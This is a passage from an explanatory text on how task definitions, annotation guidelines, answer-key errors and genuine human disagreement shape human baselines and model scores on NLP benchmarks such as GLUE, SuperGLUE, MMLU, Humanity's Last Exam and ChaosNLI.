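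| GLUE average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 |

With 1,000 or fewer labeled examples, BERT did worse than people on both the Quora pairs and MRPC, so its lead on these subtasks depended on how many examples it had. Even 500 examples is 25 times as many as the workers saw.

The check does not show what BERT learned from the extra examples. On MultiNLI, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, workers scored 92% after 20 practice items, so its definition can't have been very obscure. BERT still lost 20 points when its training set was cut to 1,000 examples. A model of that generation needed examples to learn the skill as well as the dataset's conventions, and the Quora scores reflect both.

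### The "same sense" of a word

Researchers knew long before GLUE that human agreement depends on how they define the task. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) used the rate at which human judges agree as the upper bound on how well a program could identify the sense of a word. They had two very different estimates of that rate.

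The lower figure came from an experiment by Julia Jorgensen. She gave nine people sentences on filing cards, each with one of twelve common nouns such as "head", "way" and "life", and had them sort the cards by sense. Gale and colleagues converted her results into a percentage and got 68% agreement. On words with more than one sense, a program that always picks the most common sense is right about 75% of the time. If judges agree less often than that, their labels are of little use for testing whether another program does better.

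For the higher estimate, five judges read definitions from a learner's dictionary and then compared 82 pairs of short encyclopedia passages. They only had to decide whether a word such as "antenna" or "drum" had the same sense in both. On average, a judge matched the majority on 96.8% of the pairs, or 99.1% excluding the one judge who often disagreed.

The definitions are only one of the differences between the two experiments. An insect's antenna and a television antenna are easy to tell apart, while "way" has many overlapping senses. Deciding whether two uses match is also easier than sorting a whole stack of cards. The percentages measure different things too, because Gale and colleagues compared each judge with a majority that included the judge's own vote. Based on the judges' individual results, two of them would agree with each other on about 94% of the pairs. Jorgensen's subjects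 also had dictionary definitions in the second of their two sessions, and the 68% combines both sessions. Gale and colleagues say they were looking for a task on which judges would agree, and the "upper bound" on the task they found was almost 30 points higher.

WiC, the SuperGLUE subtask whose annotators had no list of senses, has the same format as their test. It takes its sentences from the examples in WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary. Its makers reasoned that such resources choose examples that clearly separate a word's senses.

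Declerck and colleagues report a small test of that assumption at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022. They showed 25 participants six WiC items and asked whether the word had the same meaning in both contexts.

| Word in two contexts | Answer key | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the *line* was dead / a dedicated *line* | same | 11 | 14 |
| *fall* asleep / she *fell* to pieces | same | 7 | 17 |
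| a depressing *picture* of life / no clear *picture* of himself | different | 18 | 7 |
| a mother's *love* / her first *love* (the theater) | different | 9 | 16 |
| dough that does not *work* easily / *work* the phones | different | 9 | 16 |
| *take* sugar in coffee / *take* a reading | different | 4 | 21 |

The majority contradicted the key on the first three items. Altogether, 78 of the 149 votes (52%) matched the key, about what people would get by guessing at random. The items show that some of WiC's labels depend on how a dictionary divides a word into senses. A dictionary could reasonably put "fall asleep" and "fall to pieces" under one sense, as a change into a new state, but a reader who has only the two sentences cannot know that it did. Six chosen items can't show how people would do on WiC as a whole, and many of the participants, who were at a conference in Denmark, were probably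 not native speakers of English.

### Rules or opinions

Whether it is fair to mark such a reader wrong depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two purposes. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the definition in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. A social media company needs these labels to train a system that enforces its content policy. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and the labels serve as a survey of opinion.

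The same human score means different things under the two approaches. When the labels are prescriptive, it measures how well people learned and applied the rules. If a person's answer doesn't match the label, someone made an error or the rules may have a gap. A person who disagrees with the rules can still get a perfect score by following them.

When the labels are descriptive, no answer is wrong. Suppose 60% of people find a post toxic and the answer key records the majority view. The other 40% lose a point for answering honestly, so the score measures how typical a person's opinions are. The score also depends on whose opinions went into the key. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic.

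To see how much the approach matters, they randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in Britain to three groups of 20. All the groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
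| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.)

These percentages can be read as human baselines. If one worker's labels were the answer key and another worker took the test, the second worker would score 73.9% on average in the group that gave personal opinions and 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines. Both groups labeled the same posts and workers were assigned to them at random, so the guidelines account for the 20-point difference.

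Workers given the one-sentence definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their own opinions. Under that definition, hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, but workers had to decide for themselves what counts as abuse. Many human baselines use instructions of about that length.

The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which the three original annotators had split two to one, and clear cases need fewer rules. Guidelines can be very long (Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them, according to a document leaked in 2021), but even careful people who follow good rules will disagree on some items.

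Few datasets are purely one kind or the other. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets about hate speech and other abuse, and judged that five clearly followed one approach. WiC is also a mixture. Its annotators had to rely on their own sense of what a word means, as in a survey, but their answers were scored against the way a dictionary divides the word's meanings.

### What makes guidelines work

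Longer definitions do not always help. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias. For each kind, they wrote short and long versions of three definitions based on earlier research and assigned them at random.

The choice of definition changed the ratings for all four kinds, most of all for "linguistic bias". The average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice, 3.40 when it was about grammar that shifts responsibility for an action, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average rating was on the "biased" side under the first definition and on the "unbiased" side under the other two. Two benchmarks for linguistic bias could therefore have answer keys that contradict each other on the same article.

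The longer definitions detectably changed the ratings only for linguistic bias, by about a quarter of a point. Agreement between people given the same definition was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 for the long definitions and 0.35 for the short ones.

Wessel and colleagues added a different kind of text than Röttger and colleagues did, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Wessel and colleagues kept the meaning of each definition constant, so their long versions added explanation and examples but no rules for borderline cases or examples of what does not count. People who already understand the general idea of hate speech or biased language gain little from more explanation of it and need to know how to label borderline articles and posts.

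An experiment in political science gave a similar result. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labeled texts from 14 published studies themselves, using guidelines they had compiled from the original articles. They worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases. On one task, whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement (alpha) was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, added explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. When they labeled the same 100 texts again, alpha rose to 0.64.

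Part of the increase may have come from practice, since the same three people had seen the texts before and had written the new rules. But most of the recent language models in the study, which had no memory of the first round, also agreed better with the human labels with the new guidelines. Two small models from 2024 did worse, perhaps because the longer rules were too complicated for them. Nakamura and colleagues revised the guidelines for only one of the 14 tasks, one where agreement had been poor. On a task about negative campaigning, alpha was already 0.87, which left little to improve.

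### Examples that people imitate

Most guidelines include examples, and these can influence people in unintended ways. The risk is greatest when crowdworkers write the questions for a benchmark, as they did for SQuAD. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 such benchmarks, which contained between two and 19 examples for each type of question. On average, 73% of the examples followed one dominant pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the questions the workers then wrote.

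In one part of MC-TACO, a benchmark about time, all the examples shown to question writers began with "how long", and 88% of the test questions use the same wording. The examples were at least partly responsible, because the dominant patterns were much less common when Parmar and colleagues had people write questions for MC-TACO and one other benchmark without seeing any examples. "How long" may also be the natural way to ask about duration.

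A model trained on thousands of these questions can learn to handle the favored pattern especially well. Parmar and colleagues tested this on seven of the benchmarks with models from around 2020. When they trained the smaller models only on questions that followed the pattern, the average F1 was 55.9 on test questions that also followed it and 42.2 on the others. With the full training sets, the gap was four points, and for larger models between one and two. Questions that break the pattern may also be harder for other reasons, so imitation may not explain all of the difference.

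The researchers did not test people, but people have less to gain from such a pattern, since they see at most a few dozen questions before a test. The examples would then raise the model's score relative to the human one. They also narrow the benchmark, because scores on a test made up mostly of "how long" questions are weak evidence of how well people or models handle other ways of asking about time.

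### Language models with and without the guidelines

BERT had to learn what a label meant from training examples. Today's chatbots accept written instructions, so researchers can give them the guidelines and measure directly how much difference they make.

Kim, Islamaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the NCBI Disease Corpus. The model had to mark the exact words of each disease mention and assign it to one of four categories. Its F1 was 0.36 with a brief prompt, 0.46 with the corpus's own guidelines, and 0.58 after a human expert revised the guidelines in response to the model's mistakes.

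The starting score was low largely because GPT-4o used different boundaries or categories from the annotators. When the researchers ignored the categories and accepted any answer that overlapped with the right words, the score with the brief prompt was 0.74, which shows that GPT-4o had found most of the diseases. A medical expert who had never seen the guidelines would probably also lose points over boundaries and categories.

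A follow-up by Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, gave three newer models the guidelines of three medical datasets. The table shows the F1 scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). The last column gives its scores after it had repeatedly revised the guidelines to fix its own mistakes on ten practice documents.

| Dataset | Brief prompt | With guidelines | With revised guidelines |
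|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BioRED (several kinds of biomedical terms) | 0.74 | 0.76 | slightly higher |

The revisions typically added only 0.01 to 0.03. The other two models, from Google and DeepSeek, also gained more than 20 points on NCBI Disease from the original guidelines and less on the other datasets. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had the medical knowledge but lacked the conventions. The uneven gains fit that explanation, since the guidelines helped most where the labels differed most from a model's defaults, and NCBI Disease has four categories of disease mention that few readers would guess.

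Even with the guidelines, GPT-5 scored well below systems trained on the corpus, which reach an F1 of about 0.92 on the official test set. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Kim and colleagues used different documents, but part of the gap may come from knowledge missing from the guidelines. In many annotation projects, new annotators label a few documents, compare their work with the existing labels and learn from the differences. They may not write down what they learn.

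People who take a benchmark to set a human baseline rarely get much training. The workers who set GLUE's human baseline had a page of instructions and 20 practice items. Their preparation was closer to that of a chatbot given a prompt than to that of BERT, which was trained on 364,000 labeled pairs of Quora questions. A fair comparison with BERT on this task would have used people who had spent months labeling questions by Quora's standards.

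## Errors in the answer key

A recorded answer that breaks Quora's standards is a label error. A careful person who understands the task loses a point on it, and even months of practice with those standards would not help.

Declerck and colleagues print several suspect items from SuperGLUE. In one from MultiRC, people read a paragraph about force and mark every correct answer to a question about what changes a moving object's motion. The key lists "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. The phrases mean the same thing, so anyone who treats them alike gets one of them wrong and, under MultiRC's all-or-nothing metric, gets no credit for the question.

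Another item comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The passage describes shower gel as a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer in the key is yes. Perhaps the annotator misread the question as whether it is all right to do so.

Declerck and colleagues looked for label errors only in subtasks with suspiciously low human scores and did not count them, so their examples do not show how common these errors are in SuperGLUE.

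### How wrong entries get in

Some errors come from careless workers. One worker writing unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0 apparently changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

Other errors come from copying. MMLU's makers collected its questions from free online sources with the help of students, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) traces many faults to that step. In College Chemistry, some questions that ran over several lines in the original were split, so that part of the question became option A and the original option D was lost. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which the reader cannot see. In Formal Logic, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although both mean "F and L and not C". Questions on law and accounting are based on American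 rules but don't include that information, and their answers can go out of date when the rules change.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose every question has k options, one of which is correct. Let a be a person's true accuracy, and let e be the share of questions for which the key names a wrong option.

- Where the key is right, which is a share 1 − e of the questions, the person scores with probability a.
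- Where the key is wrong, a right answer never scores. A wrong answer scores only if it happens to be the option in the key. If mistakes fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong options, the chance of that is 1/(k − 1).

Together these give

expected score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)

For a person with a true accuracy of 95%, a key with 6% errors and four options per question, this is

0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06/3 = 0.893 + 0.001 = 0.894

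The person loses 5.7 points for right answers that the key marks wrong and gains 0.1 points for wrong answers that match the key's errors. Someone who knows every answer would score 94%.

The formula assumes that label errors are as common on easy questions as on hard ones, and that a person's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. The second assumption is doubtful, because an option that misled whoever wrote the key will probably mislead other people too. When they choose that option they are marked correct, so label errors lower their scores by less than the formula predicts.

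Under these assumptions, label errors shrink the differences between test-takers' expected scores but do not change their order. If 6% of labels are wrong and each question has four options, each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.92 points to the expected score. If correcting the key changes a ranking, either the change is due to chance or an assumption was wrong, for example because a model makes the same mistakes as the key.

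### When a model has learned the mistakes

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A person who answers every question correctly scores 940. A model answers 893 of the 940 correctly keyed questions correctly (95%) and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 54 of the other 60. The model scores 947, higher than the person, although it answered at most 899 questions correctly and the person answered all 1,000 correctly.

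A model can learn the key's mistakes in two ways. Systems like BERT could learn them from training examples with the same kinds of errors. Chatbots learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include the test and its answers.

Gema and colleagues report a possible sign of such memorization. In the seven MMLU subjects with the most errors, models generally did worse on faulty questions than on sound ones, as expected. But in Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions. This is weak evidence, at least for law, because "faulty" includes questions with missing context. A model that assumes American law will match the key without having seen the question.

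### MMLU-Redux

Gema and colleagues measured how many of MMLU's questions are faulty by having 14 experts check 5,700 of them, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option was marked correct in the answer key. They also compared the question with its original source where they could find it. The resulting dataset is called MMLU-Redux.

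More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty. The estimate for all of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, presumably because the sample gives small subjects with many errors as much weight as large ones. Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. Of these, 33 had the wrong answer in the key, 14 were unclear, and four had more than one correct option.

If all the faults in MMLU were wrong keys, someone who knew every answer would score about 93.5%. (The 89.8% estimate for experts rests largely on results from real exams and so escapes this loss. By the formula, the same experts would get about 84% against MMLU's own key.)

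Removing the faulty questions raised Virology scores by about 30 points:

| Model | All Virology questions | Sound questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 91% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 60% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first stable version) | 55% | 91% |

Among the ten models that Gema and colleagues re-scored, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. They stress a move from 16th to first, which overstates the change because 16th was its place on a longer public leaderboard. Only 43 sound questions remained, so 93% means 40 right answers and 91% means 39. The audit is good evidence that faults in the key hid most of what these models knew about viruses, but it can't show which of them knew the most.

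In the same comparison, GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when the faulty questions were left out, which is hard to believe. A model that got 9% of all the questions wrong could get 57% of the remaining ones wrong only if most of the questions had been removed. The two runs probably differed in some other way, such as how often the model declined to answer or used the wrong format.

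### The "platinum" benchmarks

Developers often stop reporting a benchmark once models reach about 95%, assuming that the remaining errors are in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on samples from 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave every question to several leading models and reviewed those that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answers in the key, removed badly written questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

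| Sample | Questions | Removed | Answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 600 | 53 | 4 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP (reading) | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| VQA v2.0 (questions about images) | 600 | 352 | not counted |

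Bad questions were much more common than good questions with wrong answers in the key. In one case of a wrong answer, a SVAMP problem begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and asks how many bags of cookies there are, but the key lists 2 instead of 14.

On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures, but some failures were real. Most of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed a Winograd question in which someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". The models had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

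On GSM8K, SVAMP, TabFact and VQA, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate reported for leading models. The models must therefore have matched the answer key on some of the faulty questions, whether because they had memorized the key's answer or because the question was ambiguous and the key's answer fit one reasonable reading. Among high scores on such a benchmark, a higher score can mean that a model is better at guessing the key's answers.

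Those models date from January 2025. Today's are much stronger, but they still make mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts in groups of four related ones. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. On average, these five got every prompt right on every repeat in 85.8% of the groups. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers were on visual tasks. If a few percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, researchers could easily mistake such failures for errors in the answer key.

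### Humanity's Last Exam

Errors are harder to spot when few people can answer the questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and, according to the research group Epoch AI, competed for $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the test's solutions as known, unambiguous and easy to verify.

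The makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and this kind of filter raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 90% of the other 950. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95. If the models answer the 50 faulty questions correctly, it keeps all of those too, because the models' answers don't match the key. Faulty questions then make up 34% of the remaining 145, up from 5% of those submitted, and reviewers have to find them.

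FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, compared HLE's biology and chemistry answers with the published literature. According to AI World, the laboratory found many contradictions and blamed a process that favored trick questions, such as one about the rarest noble gas on Earth in a particular year. It selected a smaller set of questions that both human experts and its own literature-search program had confirmed.

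*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked every question in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether it was valid. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and a final review approved 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved.

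Fewer than 73% of HLE's keys are bad, because many revisions affect only the explanation, which isn't scored, and an unresolved question may be sound. Some corrections are also debatable. For example, one question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it word by word. It asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly below 1, because chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but the original author was describing something that happens in practice.

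The effect on scores was large. In this table, "changed questions" are those with a revised question or answer.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
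| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models' ranking on the whole test stayed the same. Most models gained about 26% as much on the whole test as on the changed questions, which suggests that about a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect the score.

The changed questions were also surprisingly easy. If they make up 26% of the test, Grok 4.1 scored about 24% on the unchanged questions and 43% on the changed ones after revision. The filter would produce this gap, because a wrong key makes an easy question look hard. But the unchanged questions probably include the 689 unresolved ones, some of which may have wrong keys. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence when they checked and repaired questions, so some of the new keys may be biased toward answers that models tend to give.

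HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. The announcement does not explain how the makers checked the questions. HLE-Diamond is also a selection of questions, so the difference between a model's scores on the two versions would not measure the effect of corrections alone.

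Models answer HLE-Diamond in their own words, and a second model compares each answer with the key, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Because there is no short list of options, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong entry in the key by chance. The second term of the formula is therefore close to zero, which leaves about a(1 − e).

### Finding the errors

Expert review of a random sample, as in MMLU-Redux, is the only one of these methods that gives a fair estimate of how common errors are. It is expensive, and experts can disagree. When three experts checked the same MMLU questions for faults, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 1.0 in Formal Logic but 0.67 in Virology and 0.64 in Human Sexuality.

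Using models to flag suspect items takes less effort than checking every item by hand. If several strong models give the same answer and the key has another, the key may be wrong. A model's stated confidence can also help, since Zhai and colleagues found that it was strongly associated with errors in the question or key. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between how sure a model is and how often it is right) fell from 63 to 28 after revision. Many of its confident answers had been marked wrong under the original key.

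Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, looks for questions that strong answerers miss and weak ones get right. A common version models the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(θ − d)))

where θ is the answerer's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. On a sound question s is positive. If the key names a tempting wrong option, weak models may choose it while strong ones do not, and s turns negative. But if every model misses a question because the key is wrong, it just looks very difficult, and an expert has to tell the difference.

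The estimates also need many answerers. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) applies these methods to 428 HLE questions to examine whether HLE's eight subject areas measure different abilities and which levels of ability the test measures precisely. It uses answers from 29 models, which are few for judging any single question.

Checking only the questions that models miss also favors the models. In the earlier example of a test with 60 label errors, a model might get 900 of the 940 sound questions right. On the faulty ones, it might give the right answer 45 times and the key's wrong answer 15 times, for a total score of 915. A person who is always right would score 940. If checkers then review every question the model missed and correct the 45 label errors they find, the model's score rises to 960 and the person's to 985. With a fully correct key,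 the scores would be 945 and 1,000, so the real gap is 55 questions, but the measured gap is still 25. Each of the 15 remaining errors gives the model a point for a wrong answer and takes a point from the person for a right one.

Vendrow and colleagues reduced this risk by using several models, so an error escapes their check only if every model agrees with the key. They acknowledge that such errors make their counts lower bounds. Experts could also read a random sample of the questions that every model got "right", along with those that people missed and models did not. If the key were wrong for 4 of 200 questions in the random sample, about 2% of all the questions that every model got "right" would probably need correcting.

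## Questions on which careful people disagree

An expert who reviews a disputed item will sometimes conclude that both the answer in the key and an answer marked wrong are correct. In the tenth sentence pair, for example, two readers may disagree without either having slipped or misread the question, because one thinks that a minister who declined to comment said nothing and the other thinks that declining says something.

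Label variation is the disagreement that remains among careful annotators who understand the task. A label error, by contrast, is wrong by the task's own definition, and the person who made it would usually correct it if asked. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the second word implies that the answers can't all be right. She traces it to three sources:

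- **Genuine disagreement about hard cases.** Two lexicographers may have good reasons for opposite views on whether "fall asleep" and "fall to pieces" use the same sense of "fall".
- **Subjectivity.** Whether a comment is toxic depends partly on who reads it.
- **Several plausible answers.** Someone who is asked "Everything ok?" replies "I'm just mad at my agent". This could mean yes, since it is nothing serious, or no.

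A benchmark with one correct label per item takes a point from everyone who gives another reasonable answer, which also lowers the ceiling.

### Whether one sentence follows from another

Researchers have studied label variation most closely in textual inference, the task in MultiNLI. Annotators label each pair of sentences as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction (the two conflict) or neutral (neither).

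In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement on this task is just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 crowdworkers per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

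If a pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, their ratings should form a single hump around that answer, whereas ratings from people who fall into camps should form several. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings, fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have more, and checked which better predicted the ten. The choice of curve made no difference on most pairs. Where it did, the curve with several humps nearly always predicted better, so the ratings they had set aside fell into the same camps as the rest. According to Plank, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. The disagreement also persisted when they collected more ratings and when they changed how much context people saw.

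This rules out random carelessness as the main cause, but people may still have understood the task differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions short, with three examples, so some of the camps may reflect different ideas of what the slider meant.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels per item for the ChaosNLI dataset. They used 1,599 items from MultiNLI and 1,514 from SNLI, a similar dataset based on photo captions. For each of these items, only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. ChaosNLI also includes 1,532 items from a related test in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for a story.

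Workers faced stricter screening than in most human baseline studies. They had to get five easy items right to start, and about 40% of those who tried the textual inference test failed. After that, one item in ten was a check with a clear answer, and anyone who scored below 75% on these checks had to stop. The table shows four of the items, with the sentences shortened.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Five original labels | 100 new labels |
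|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| Some men at a bar see a blonde with a "fabulous face and figure" | The men didn't appreciate her figure | 3 contradiction, 2 neutral | 56 contradiction, 44 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
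| He saw Adrin cocking a pair of pistols | He saw Adrin preparing to fire | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

People are split on the first two items, and collecting more labels did not settle the disagreement. On the last two, nearly everyone agrees on an answer that differs from the original key. Five people are too few to tell these cases apart. If 60% of people favor one of two labels, a random group of five will give the other label a majority about 32% of the time.

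The new majority differed from the original one on 25% of the relabeled SNLI items and 32% of the relabeled MultiNLI items. These items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the items on which four or five of the original annotators had agreed.

The ChaosNLI study included a small check that collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average spread of opinion (measured by entropy) was about that of a 94–6 split, compared with about 76–24 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. Workers in the main study got only about 92% of the clear items right, so slips alone could explain a 94–6 split, but not a 50–50 split.

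### Models on the split items

BERT and its successors matched the majority label on about 90% of the items where the 100 people agreed most, and on about 50% of those where they agreed least. When 52 people choose one label and 48 another, the majority label is almost arbitrary, and a person picked at random would match it only 52% of the time, so a model can miss it without having misunderstood the item. Nie and colleagues therefore doubt that comparing models on such items is useful.

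They also recruited a second group, which gave another 100 labels to each of 200 items per dataset. The table compares this group's majority vote with RoBERTa-large, the most accurate of the models on these items.

| | SNLI items, original key | SNLI items, new majority | MultiNLI items, original key | MultiNLI items, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the second group | 77.5% | 94% | 66% | 86% |
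| RoBERTa-large | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |

RoBERTa and the group are effectively tied when scored against the original MultiNLI key, since a gap of 1.4 points is too small to be meaningful with 200 items. The group leads by more than 22 points when the majority answer of 100 people is used as the key instead. RoBERTa had trained on over 900,000 pairs from the two datasets, so it may have learned habits of their annotators that most people don't share.

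RoBERTa is outdated, but researchers still use ChaosNLI. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses it to study training language models with ambiguous labels. Tests of newer models on other datasets, discussed below, show similar results. The models do well where people agree on the answer or where the scoring rule accepts more than one.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

A count of labels can't show whether a minority of annotators made a mistake or hold a reasonable view. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell the two apart by asking for reasons. Four annotators labeled 500 of the MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, but had to explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

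Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it later stood by their own explanation. In one item, annotators judged whether the statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each implies that they can cost as much as $5. Two chose neutral because the highest price can't be inferred from a low one, and both stood by this. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, and both later rejected their own explanations.

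| | All labels | After removing those their authors rejected | After removing those the other annotators rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different labels per item, on average | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

(The last column starts again from all the labels and keeps those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted.)

By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) were errors, so at most 129 of the 500 items (26%) contained one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report errors on 188 items, but that figure probably includes every item on which an annotator rejected an explanation, even if another explanation for the same label was accepted. Some of what looks like variation is error. But much of the disagreement remained, and at least a quarter of the items still had two or more labels defended by the annotators who chose them.

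Annotators who read other people's explanations may be persuaded to change their answers, which does not make their first answers mistakes. In the newspaper item, two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for the "contradiction" label that its author had rejected. The rise in agreement is also partly automatic, because removing unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. The annotators were three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, so they may have agreed more than the general public would.

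Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors. GPT-4 did better than the specialized methods but worse than people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the dataset's repeated judgments to separate the difficulty of an item from lasting differences between annotators.

Careful people can disagree even when the subject matter is precise. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used sentences from abstracts of research papers in category theory, a branch of mathematics. The mathematicians on the research team agreed on 80 of the 89 sentence pairs they all checked. One disputed case in the wider project began with the statement that some axioms "resemble" those of a certain structure. This contradicts the claim that they are the axioms of that structure if "resemble" implies "but are not the same", and knowing the mathematics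 doesn't settle that question about English.

### People against embedding models

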